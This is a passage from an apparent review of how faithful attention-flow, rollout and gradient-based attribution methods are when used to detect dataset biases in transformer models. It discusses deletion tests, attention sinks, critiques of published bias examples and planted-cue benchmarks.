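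The DistilBERT result is much weaker. A correlation of 0.14 means the two rankings were almost unrelated, and the test covered only 100 sentences. The gradients may partly explain the low correlation, because slightly changing a word's vector can have a different effect from removing the word. Attribution methods also often disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Still, DistilBERT is more like the classifiers developers want to debug than the verb model is, and the experiment gives little reason to trust flow for DistilBERT.

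Blank-out is an appealing test because it depends only on the model's behaviour, but it can miss reliance when several words have the same effect. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either is enough for a negative prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Blank-out can also overstate importance when inputs work only together. You et al. give the example of a model that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero removes the whole output, so each input gets a score of 24 and the scores add up to 72. Missed reliance is the greater concern when looking for dataset biases, because blank-out can miss both of two spurious cues that usually occur together.

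### Deletion tests on text classifiers

A deletion test removes many tokens at once, in the order of their scores. *Generalized Attention Flow* uses two such measures. For each text, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the top 10 percent of tokens, then the top 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. If p is the model's original probability for its predicted label and p′ is its probability after masking, the measures are:

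- **AOPC** (area over the perturbation curve), the average of p − p′. Higher is better.
- **Log-odds**, the average of log(p′/p). Lower is better.

Despite its name, the second measure is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds. It separates cases that look similar under AOPC. If masking lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the difference is 0.81 and the logarithm is about −2.3. If it lowers the probability to 0.009, the difference rises only to 0.89, but the logarithm doubles to about −4.6.

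Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on four sets of reviews and one set of news articles. The AOPC results for six of them were:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Plain flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
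| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Plain flow beat raw attention on four of the five datasets, but on IMDB it had the lowest score of all 14 methods. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, beat plain flow on all five datasets. So did AttCAT, which combines attention weights with gradients and the tokens' vectors.

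AGF, the version of flow that multiplies attention weights by their gradients, came first on four datasets. Its lead was large on IMDB but only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. GF, which uses the gradients without the attention weights, scored 0.491 on IMDB, so most of the improvement there came from the gradients.

On Yelp, AGF came third by AOPC, behind AttCAT and PartialLRP. PartialLRP, which passes the prediction's score backwards through the network, had an AOPC of 0.443. By log-odds, AGF came sixth, just behind raw attention. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the reviews are responsible. If they are right, this is a serious limitation, because the text that developers need to debug is often just as messy.

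They also masked the lowest-scored tokens first, which should barely change the prediction if the scores are right. On IMDB, this lowered the probability by an average of 0.061 for plain flow, 0.151 for raw attention and 0.014 for AGF. So plain flow was fairly good at identifying unimportant words in these reviews, even though it was poor at identifying the most important ones. That could help a developer decide which words to ignore, but a developer looking for a spurious cue would start with the highest-scored words.

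These results apply only loosely to attention flow as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. In the benchmark, flow can go to every position in the last layer, although a BERT-type classifier uses only the classification token. The tables also have no row for tokens masked in random order. Removing up to 90 percent of a review in any order will usually lower the model's confidence, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 0.371 comes from identifying the tokens the model relied on.

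An example in the same paper uses the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", which the model classified as positive. AGF highlighted "cute" and "smart", while plain flow spread its scores almost evenly. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht count this in favour of AGF, but they are judging the heatmap by what a person would expect. That tests plausibility and doesn't establish that the model relied on "cute".

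### Image models, where rollout wins and fails

Recent controlled comparisons mostly test rollout rather than flow, and most use vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. The comparisons are still informative about flow because both methods use only attention weights, though they can rank tokens differently.

Rollout did very well in a test from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026). The images were maps of semiconductor wafers showing which chips had failed. Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded the model's confidence in its prediction. They then measured the area under the curve of confidence against pixels removed, where lower is better. Rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211. Three other models, each with a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM,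 scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

Blurring the pixels instead of setting them to zero eliminated rollout's lead. Its score in a single training run rose from 0.221 to 0.693 (lower is better), and the best of the other models scored 0.559. On a wafer map, zero is the background value, so setting a pixel to zero erases the evidence of a failed chip. Blurring replaces the pixel with a mixture of its neighbours. Failed chips often cluster, so the blur can partly restore the pattern the test was supposed to remove. Rollout was especially vulnerable to this because it marked small, scattered spots.

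On photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four, at 0.770. But its heatmaps overlapped the most with the actual defects, so a person inspecting the images would probably have trusted them.

Jia and colleagues paired each method with a different model, so these comparisons don't isolate rollout. They also applied RISE to every model. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to the regions that tend to be visible when the model is confident. On the same vision transformer, RISE beat rollout on both the wafers (0.093 against 0.221) and the photographs (0.656 against 0.770). The test favors RISE because RISE also works by hiding parts of the image, but the gap on the wafers is large.

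*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on a standard vision transformer with 1,000 photographs. Rollout was the most stable under slight changes to the images. But its maps were nearly flat, and a method that gave every image the same flat map would be perfectly stable. The highest point of the rollout map fell inside a box around the object 64 percent of the time, against about 61 percent for a random point. Rollout also came last, at −0.120, on a measure of whether higher-scored regions have larger effects on the output. No method did well on this measure, and the best scored 0.089.

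Rollout is weak partly because it ignores the class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. In their deletion test, where lower is again better, random order scored 0.512, rollout 0.413, and a version of rollout that uses gradients for the predicted class 0.336. When they averaged that version's maps over all three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients, its score rose to 0.409, which removed almost all of its advantage over plain rollout.

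Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.407, so tracing attention through all the layers didn't help here. But the classifier was right only 57 percent of the time, so the results may not carry over to a stronger one.

Chen and Nordling included attention flow itself in a test on a model that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face. They grouped each image's pixels by score and masked one group at a time. Their measure, SaCo, compares every pair of groups to see whether masking the higher-scored one changed the output more. It adds the difference between the two scores if so and subtracts it if not, then divides the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a result from −1 to 1. For example, if three groups have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two are in the wrong order, the result is (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

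A method that corrects for the value projection and uses gradients scored 0.92, the highest of the methods they compared, which included rollout and flow. The result comes from one model and one dataset. The corrected method also placed more of its attribution on skin, which carries the pulse signal (0.83 against 0.57 for rollout). This is reassuring only if the model uses the skin. Chen and Nordling mention that another model of this kind sometimes responded to red clothing, and a faithful map of such a model would have to highlight the clothes.

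Each layer of this pulse model attends to a few regions and gives all the others zero weight. Chen and Nordling found that rollout and flow restored almost all of these missing connections, because a region cut off in one layer can still reach the output indirectly through others. These indirect routes do exist in the model, but flow counts them whether or not any useful information gets through.

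*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports deletion scores for models that answer questions about images. On questions the model answered correctly, rollout scored 0.429 and AttnLRP scored 0.380, where lower is better. AttnLRP passes the output's score back through both the attention weights and the value vectors.

### How deletion tests can mislead

A deletion test gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a reviewer wrote "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", deleting the highest-scored words might leave "The was and the was". The model's confidence could then fall because the model relied on the missing words or because the input is so unusual.

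Poolpol and colleagues show how much this can distort the results. When they replaced parts of the scans with an extreme black value, masking in random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346. The black patches disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered where they were. They then used attention masking, which stops the model from attending to the chosen patches without changing the image, and the gap between random order and the best method grew from 0.009 to 0.176. Attention masking can also hide a word from a text classifier.

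The choice of replacement can also change how methods rank, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that this effect was large in insertion and deletion tests. (An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the highest-scored parts first.) A good replacement must remove the information but leave the input looking natural, and these aims conflict. For example, a blur looks more natural than a black square but, unlike the square, may leave the evidence in place. The paper proposes a replacement tailored to each model, which balances the two aims better. A simpler precaution is to run the test with two different replacements, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does.

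Another remedy is to remove the highest-scored features from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that it is trained on the same kind of incomplete inputs it is tested on. Poolpol and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Hooker and colleagues, in which several attribution methods did little better than random. But the retrained model may learn to use cues that the original did not use.

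Soft perturbation keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to the word's score, instead of deleting a fixed share of the words. It then measures how close the output stays to the original. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method that gives high scores to everything can do well on this test without identifying the right words, because it keeps more of them. This could inflate attention flow's results, since attention flow tends to give similar scores to many tokens.

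To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.01. The first keeps half the words on average and the second only 41 percent. Taking the square root of the second method's scores turns them into 0.9 and 0.1, so both methods keep half. Huang and Chan also run the test in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention after losing words, and in the other, it keeps the attention it calculated for the full text. The second way suits attention flow better, because flow describes the routes for the original input and doesn't show how the model would redirect its attention.

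Even careful tests can give conflicting results about which method is more faithful. You et al. compared AttnLRP with a variant that passes scores back only through the value vectors and treats the attention weights as constants. On a BERT model classifying film reviews, AttnLRP did better in insertion and deletion tests, but the variant's scores matched leave-one-out results more closely.

All these measures average over many words and texts, but a developer looking for a bias may need to find one word that matters in a few hundred examples. A method could score well by ranking "wonderful" and "boring" highly and still miss a spurious cue. Planted-cue tests, in which researchers insert a known cue into the training data, check for such misses more directly.

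### Preferences of the methods themselves

Attribution methods can also give certain positions or words higher scores regardless of what the model learned. In the random-string experiment by Kamp and colleagues, simple gradient scores favoured the first position of the newer model's inputs, while integrated gradients gave full stops higher scores than commas. A developer who saw full stops highlighted in a heatmap could easily mistake this pattern for a punctuation bias in the data.

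The preferences depended on the trained model as well as the method. Kamp and colleagues trained each type of model ten times with different random starting values, and the patterns differed between runs by more than chance would explain. A heatmap that shifts after retraining may therefore reflect a new random start rather than a change in the data. The newer model was no less biased overall. Where one of the two models had a stronger preference for positions, it tended to have a weaker one for particular words.

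They then trained the models to recognise whether real sentences describe a cause and its effect. In both the artificial and the real data, the method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased. In the older BERT model, the position preferences appeared mostly towards the end of the input. Comparing several methods can therefore help identify an unreliable one, although methods that agree may still share a bias.

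A developer could use the same idea to check attention flow by shuffling the labels in their dataset, training a second model on the shuffled data and computing flow scores for both models. If a comma scores just as highly in the second model, its score in the original model is not evidence that the real labels taught that model to rely on commas.

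## Do the published examples of bias found with attention flow hold up?

Metzger and colleagues gave three examples of possible bias: a sentiment classifier that an emoji could sway, two language models that favoured the first token, and a translation that made a pilot male. None of them shows that attention flow found a fault in a training dataset. Editing the sentence revealed the emoji's effect, the first-token pattern probably has little to do with the content of the training data, and the translation example offers only a suggestion about where to look next.

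### The killer and the emoji

The sentiment classifier was RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, fine-tuned to label tweets as negative, neutral or positive. Metzger and colleagues gave it three versions of a sentence and got these probabilities:

| Input | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is a killer. | 0.955 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| John is a good killer. | 0.895 | 0.097 | 0.008 |
| John is a good killer (smiling emoji) | 0.098 | 0.317 | 0.585 |

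Comparing the predictions revealed the emoji's influence, since adding it turned the label positive, while adding "good" made little difference. Flow averaged over the heads did not reveal this influence. The emoji scored low, and "killer" scored highest in all three sentences, excluding special tokens such as the classification token. A developer who saw only the third heatmap would have thought the model relied mainly on "killer", which makes the positive label harder to understand.

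The emoji did stand out when Metzger and colleagues computed flow for one head at a time. Some heads gave it a flow of 1.0, the highest possible, and they suggest in the appendix that this could explain the prediction. But if a head spreads its attention evenly in every layer of an encoder, every token has a flow of 1.0, because each token's many weak routes add up. A flow of 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that a head attended only to the emoji, and it is informative only if other tokens scored lower in the same head.

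Searching through the heads afterwards also makes a match likely. RoBERTa has 12 heads per layer, so there are 12 single-head networks to search. If each network favoured one of ten tokens at random, there would be a 72 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one favoured the emoji. Real heads don't behave randomly, so a better check would be to look at the flow for the full stop that took the emoji's place in the second sentence. If the same heads gave it a flow of 1.0, they may just favour whatever ends the sentence. Metzger and colleagues don't discuss this comparison.

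The edit is much better evidence of reliance than either kind of heatmap, although it removed the full stop as well as adding the emoji. The emoji is by far the more likely cause, and an edit that kept the full stop would show whether it was the cause in this sentence.

It's less clear that relying on the emoji is a fault. Metzger and colleagues call the positive label false, but someone who tweets that John is "a good killer" with a smiling emoji may be praising how he plays a video game. Emojis are evidence of sentiment in tweets, and a classifier that ignored them would probably do worse. The model may still give them too much weight, but we can't tell that from one sentence. Metzger and colleagues also didn't report how often smiling emojis came with positive labels in the training tweets, so the example doesn't connect the model's behaviour to its dataset.

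### The first token and attention sinks

The two language models were GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations. In both, the first token had the most flow, whatever the input. In one DialoGPT example, the first token, "The", had more than twice the flow of any other token. Metzger and colleagues suggested that DialoGPT might benefit from attending so much to the first token because many Reddit conversations consist of very short sentences or single words. They warned people to be aware of this when applying the model to other kinds of text.

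But GPT-2, which is not a dialogue model, shows the same pattern. A better explanation is the attention sink. The attention weights from each position must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), suggested that when no token is relevant, the model puts its spare attention on a token where that attention has little effect. Other researchers had already described similar behaviour as "null attention" or a "no-op" (an operation that changes nothing).

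In the language model Gemma 7B, the head that Barbero and colleagues examined attends to the previous token and transmits a large vector if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the opening marker and changes almost nothing. A heatmap would therefore show the opening marker most strongly when the head has the least effect.

#### Does the input matter?

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having one if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, 77 percent of heads had a sink on natural text and 70 percent on random tokens. The share barely changed across 17 kinds of text. The sink therefore doesn't depend on the first word meaning anything.

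These comparisons varied the text that a finished model reads, whereas the Reddit suggestion is about the text it learned from. To study the role of training data, Gu and colleagues trained a series of small language models and changed the data in several ways:

- **Less data.** With too little training data, the sink disappeared.
- **A random first token.** When they replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the share of heads with a sink on it rose from 18 to 27 percent.
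- **Two random tokens.** When they replaced the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second. The share was 14 percent there and 2 percent on the first token.
- **A fixed token.** When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token.

Training data therefore affects attention sinks, but these experiments changed its amount and arrangement, not its subject matter. The result with a random first token is a particular reason to doubt the Reddit suggestion. If models attended to the first token because it often contained most of the message, making that token meaningless should have weakened the sink, but the sink became stronger.

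Barbero and colleagues trained one model with a special marker always in first place, and about 91 percent of its attention heads had a sink there. Without the marker, the figure fell to 0.05 percent, and the model became much worse at predicting text. The sink in that model depended on the marker because of how the training text was formatted.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on sequences of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Longer sequences produced more sinks, and models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost none. If short texts caused the pattern, one would expect shorter sequences to produce more sinks. However, a training sequence can contain several documents, so this experiment doesn't directly test the effect of short posts.

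#### What produces the sink?

The training objective can change how much attention a model gives the first token, even when the data stay the same. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two versions of an eight-layer model. One was trained to make a prediction at every position, as language models usually are, and the other only at the position of the answer. The every-position version gave the first token an average of 31.6 percent of its attention, and the answer-only version gave it 4.9 percent. This attention sink didn't help the model retrieve information, since accuracy was 32.0 percent with every-position training and 33.3 percent with answer-only training. The sink's strength also varied from 8.9 to 45.5 percent across three training runs of the every-position version. A developer who retrained such a model on edited data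 could therefore see the first token's score fall sharply by chance.

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the size that Metzger and colleagues used. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the code for position 1 into a vector with a few very large entries. In later layers, the heads add a learned constant to the vector that determines where each position attends. This constant matches the large entries, so it draws every position's attention towards the first position. Setting the constant to zero cut the average attention to the first position by more than half, and swapping the processed position signals of the first two positions cut it by about 94 percent.

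Many other models lack this constant and still have sinks, so they must produce them differently. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, just as the first token's vector suddenly grows. In a model with a billion parameters, Gu and colleagues reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to about 2 percent by removing the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, and the model's predictions became only slightly worse.

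The evidence for DialoGPT is indirect because none of these experiments involved retraining it on longer conversations. But an attention sink would explain its first-token pattern even if nothing about Reddit were special, and attention flow's tendency to score early tokens higher in decoders would strengthen the pattern. Removing short posts from the training data would probably not be worth the effort.

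Sinks can also appear on other tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes special tokens in BERT and RoBERTa as places where heads store redundant attention, so Metzger and colleagues had good reason to leave those tokens out when they ranked "killer" first. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200, with punctuation marks receiving attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data. A highlighted comma in such a model may reflect how common commas were in the training data and have little effect on the translation.

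### The pilot's suitcase

In the remaining example, the English-to-German model OPUS-MT translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" as "Der Pilot hat ihren Koffer verloren". "Der Pilot" refers to a male pilot, while a female pilot would normally be "die Pilotin". Metzger and colleagues point out that the English sentence doesn't strictly specify the pilot's gender, but the German one does.

They compared the flow through two heads. In the first, "pilot", "lost" and "her" scored highly in the English sentence, as did "Der Pilot" in the German one. In the second, the high-scoring words were "pilot" and "suitcase" in English and "Pilot hat" and "Koffer" in German. Since "her", "Der" and "ihren" (the German for "her") had little flow in the second head, they inferred that it had little influence on the biased translation. They recommended analysing the first head to find the cause of the bias.

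Attention flow doesn't show whether the first head caused the mistake or worked against it. "Her" is the only word in the sentence that suggests a woman, so a head that attends to it could be making "Pilotin" more likely, while other heads and the feed-forward networks outweigh its effect. In that case, switching off the head would make the masculine form even more probable.

The second head could also be responsible, even though it ignores "her". If the training translations nearly always use the masculine "Pilot" for "pilot", a model could learn to choose that form from "pilot" alone. One would expect a stereotype to work this way, and the lack of attention to "her" would then be part of the problem.

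The decoder also produces one token at a time, so it chose "Der" before it had written anything else. Flow from "Der" and "Pilot" within the German sentence can only help explain later words. Explaining why the model chose a man would require knowing what made "Der" more likely than "Die" at the first step.

Metzger and colleagues don't report an ablation, which would mean switching off either head and translating the sentence again. They also don't compare the flow with the flow for "The pilot lost his suitcase", or count the translations of "pilot" in the training data. An ablation would need some care, because same-numbered heads in different layers may have unrelated functions. The mistranslation was visible without a heatmap, so flow added only an untested idea about where in the model it arose.

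The paper's appendix adds more heatmaps and flow networks but no altered dataset or retrained model. Metzger and colleagues say their code is part of CISPA's *ML2*, a software library for machine learning on mathematical and logical problems. The library's public description mentions neither attention flow nor a corrected text dataset.

### Dropped negations and a count of the training data

A year earlier, in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used attention flow to investigate a known fault in models translating between English and Chinese. The models sometimes dropped a negation, so that the Chinese for "not fortunate" became "fortunately". They wanted to know whether too little information about the negation was reaching the decoder. If so, dropped negations should have had less flow than correctly translated ones.

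Attention flow barely distinguished correctly translated negations from dropped ones. From English to Chinese, the average flow to the decoder's last layer was 0.77 for correctly translated negations and 0.78 for dropped ones. From Chinese to English, the difference was larger (0.82 against 0.72), but the correlation between flow and dropping did not exceed 0.15 in any layer they tested for either translation direction. They concluded that analysing attention flow had little promise for detecting or fixing these errors.

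They also took the high flow to mean that the decoder had received the information. Flow can't show this, because it doesn't measure what the transmitted vectors contain. Even if the decoder did receive the information, a word with a high flow score can still be missing from the translation.

Tang and colleagues then searched the training data for a short list of negation words. In about 17.4 percent of the 24.7 million sentence pairs, only one of the two sentences contained a negation word. Such pairs could weaken the link between a negation and its translation. But when they checked 100 pairs by hand, the search had misclassified 30 of them, partly because the Chinese name for South Africa contains a character on the list.

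Tang and colleagues suggested filtering out the mismatched pairs but didn't train a model without them. Many of these pairs are probably good translations that express a negation with different words, so removing them could also do harm. Still, a simple word count gave a more specific idea of what might be wrong with the dataset than attention flow did.

### A repaired dataset, but a different attention method

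Haque, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, did alter data, retrain models and measure the result. They scored words by adding up attention weights across heads and layers, which is simpler than flow or rollout. They were concerned that a classifier might rely on words associated with a group even when a text doesn't name the group. For example, a hate-speech detector might react to "quran" after its developers stopped it from reacting to "Muslim".

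To detect this, they trained a second model to predict the gender or race connected with each text. They then measured how far its most-attended words overlapped with those of the main classifier. A value of about 0.5 or less indicates no indirect bias, and higher values indicate more overlap. For one of their repairs, they resampled the training data so that the labels no longer depended on the group, and retrained the classifier. With DistilBERT, the results were:

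| Dataset | Gap, original data | Gap, resampled data | Overlap, original data | Overlap, resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (gender) | 0.204 | 0.145 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Book reviews (gender) | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| Hate speech (race) | 0.181 | 0.016 | 0.717 | 0.709 |

For comments and reviews, the gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts the positive class ("toxic" for comments). For hate speech, it is the difference in the share of actual hate speech the model detects.

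Resampling removed about nine-tenths of the gap in hate-speech detection and lowered accuracy only from 94.5 to 94.0 percent, but the overlap in attention hardly changed. Haque and colleagues take this to mean that the model still reached individual decisions in a biased way. Another possibility is that the overlap doesn't measure what the model relies on. Either way, a developer who judged this repair by attention scores alone would have missed a large improvement.

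They also tried training the classifier on the resampled hate-speech data with a penalty for attending to the same words as the second model. The overlap fell to 0.525, but the gap rose from 0.016 to 0.038. The fall in overlap is weak evidence of a fairer model, because they calculated the overlap from the same attention weights that the penalty acts on directly.

Haque and colleagues did not use the attention scores to choose how to change the data. They resampled by groups they were already concerned about, so a developer could have made the same repair without looking at attention.

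## Can an attribution reveal a bias that nobody suspected?

Attributions can often confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the developer already suspects. There is much less evidence that they help people discover a cue nobody suspected. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers plant a cue themselves, because they then know what a good attribution should highlight.

### How to plant a cue

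To test whether an attribution method can reveal a bias, researchers need to add a cue to the data and confirm that the model uses it. Suppose they stamp a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, and a heatmap highlights only the tumour. Without that confirmation, they can't tell whether the method failed to highlight the watermark or the model didn't use it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on photographs of birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo forests could classify them accurately from either the backgrounds alone or the animals alone. A correct attribution therefore need not highlight only the background.

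Their own design weakens the genuine signal. For a task with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Add the cue according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a model and check its accuracy. A model that ignores the cue can be right, on average, in at most a share r or 1 − r of cases, whichever is larger. Higher accuracy shows that the model uses the cue.
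4. Compute attributions and measure what share of the total, ignoring signs, falls on the region where the cue can appear.

With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so nothing in the original images helps to predict them. If a model gets 95 percent of 200 test images right, it must be using the cue, because the chance of guessing that well is far below one in a trillion. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall on the cue's region.

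That region has to include places where the cue is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a model could look only at the top and treat an empty top edge as evidence for the second class. An attribution that highlights the empty top edge would then be correct.

In a newer variant, *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trains a separate model at each rate. The gap between a model's accuracy with and without the block shows how much the model relies on it. Researchers can then check whether the attributions change with this reliance, which is a stricter test than checking whether they highlight the block at all.

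### How often do attributions find the cue?

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers to separate pairs of similar bird species, using randomly assigned labels. For each classifier, they altered the images of one class with a watermark, a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise. In 70 percent of the runs, the model reached an accuracy above 95 percent, so it had clearly learned to detect the alteration.

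None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution on the altered region. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for parts of the image, did best. When the altered region covered 40 percent of the image, SHAP gave it 69 percent of the attribution on average, while a uniform map would give it 40 percent. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

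The researchers also computed heatmaps at different stages of training. A model whose accuracy is rising must be relying more on the cue, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution. No method reliably picked out the fainter cues, which people are most likely to miss by eye.

#### Attention weights

The same study comes closest to a planted-cue test of attention in text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

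In two further datasets, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The researchers trained 11 models on each dataset. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention on average, compared with about 12.6 percent for the useless articles in the first half. A developer could not have told from the attention weights which articles mattered.

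The model was a recurrent network, not a transformer. It read the review in both directions and then applied a single layer of attention. By that stage, the vector for "beer" could already contain information about the "the" before it, so the model might have picked up the cue by attending to "beer". Attention flow is designed to correct for this kind of mixing in a transformer, but it can't here because the mixing happened outside the attention layer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against raw attention weights than against attention flow.

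#### Cues in text classifiers

The most useful planted-cue test for text comes from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They kept the original examples and their labels, and added artificial examples that made each dataset 20 percent larger. In the added examples, newly invented tokens such as #0 and #1 determined the label in one of three ways:

- **Single token.** #0 means one label and #1 the other.
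- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7 percent of a fully artificial test set right, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent, so the cue was both learnable and necessary.

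Their main measure, precision, is the share of the highest-scored tokens that belong to the cue. They looked at the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, the results were:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, average of entries | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
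| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, best setting | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. Each token's gradient is a vector, which a method has to turn into one number. If the vector is (3, −3), the average of its entries is 0 but its length is about 4.2. This choice determined whether the method found the cue. On a set of Wikipedia comments, a reader using the averages would have had to go down the ranking by a mean of 43 to 74 tokens to find the whole cue. With the lengths, one or two tokens were enough.

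A method that worked well on one model didn't work as well on another. On a recurrent network, the length of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 in six of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. Gradient × input found every single-token cue in that network, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue on IMDB. A developer would need to test a method on the type of model and the type of cue they have in mind, but they can't test it on a type of cue they haven't thought of.

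The methods also disagreed on ordinary text. In one film review, the word "eastwood" scored highest by gradient length, lowest by gradient × input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. Someone wondering whether the model relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer.

Even a precision of 0.99 may overstate how easy a bias would be to discover. Anyone would notice a strange token like #0 at the top of every heatmap, but they probably wouldn't notice "the". A heatmap can also highlight both tokens of the ordered pair without showing that their order matters.

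### False alarms

An attribution method can also highlight something the model doesn't use. Yang and Kim (2019) tested this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* by pasting cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Every object appeared equally often in every type of scene, so the objects gave a scene classifier no useful information. The classifier's accuracy was 94.0 percent with the objects and 95.5 percent without them.

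A pasted dog should therefore score lower than the piece of scenery it covers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM met this condition most often. In a second test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the dog barely changed the model's output. The dog was still recognisable, and most methods other than plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave its region much higher scores in over 80 percent of the images.

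The second test may be slightly unfair. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignored every part of the dog, because one part could raise the output while another lowered it. But the heatmap could still mislead developers, who are likely to believe it because a dog in a bedroom looks like something a model might wrongly rely on.

Adebayo and three co-authors tested for false alarms more directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To measure how much a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the model now assigned to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if the share was above 85 percent and "normal"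 if it was below 10 percent.

They then gave both kinds of model images containing the tag, and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The averages were:

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
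|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the heatmaps looked almost the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. With plain gradients, the model that ignored the tag even produced the closer match. A highlighted tag is evidence of reliance only to the extent that the heatmap would look different if the model ignored the tag, so these heatmaps provide little evidence of reliance.

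The methods did even worse on the blurred background, where they struggled to show that a model relied on the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. A blur has no distinct object to highlight, and a heatmap that covers the background doesn't show whether the model uses the grass, the colour or the sharpness. Text has similar cues, such as a review's length or general style, that can't be found in any single token.

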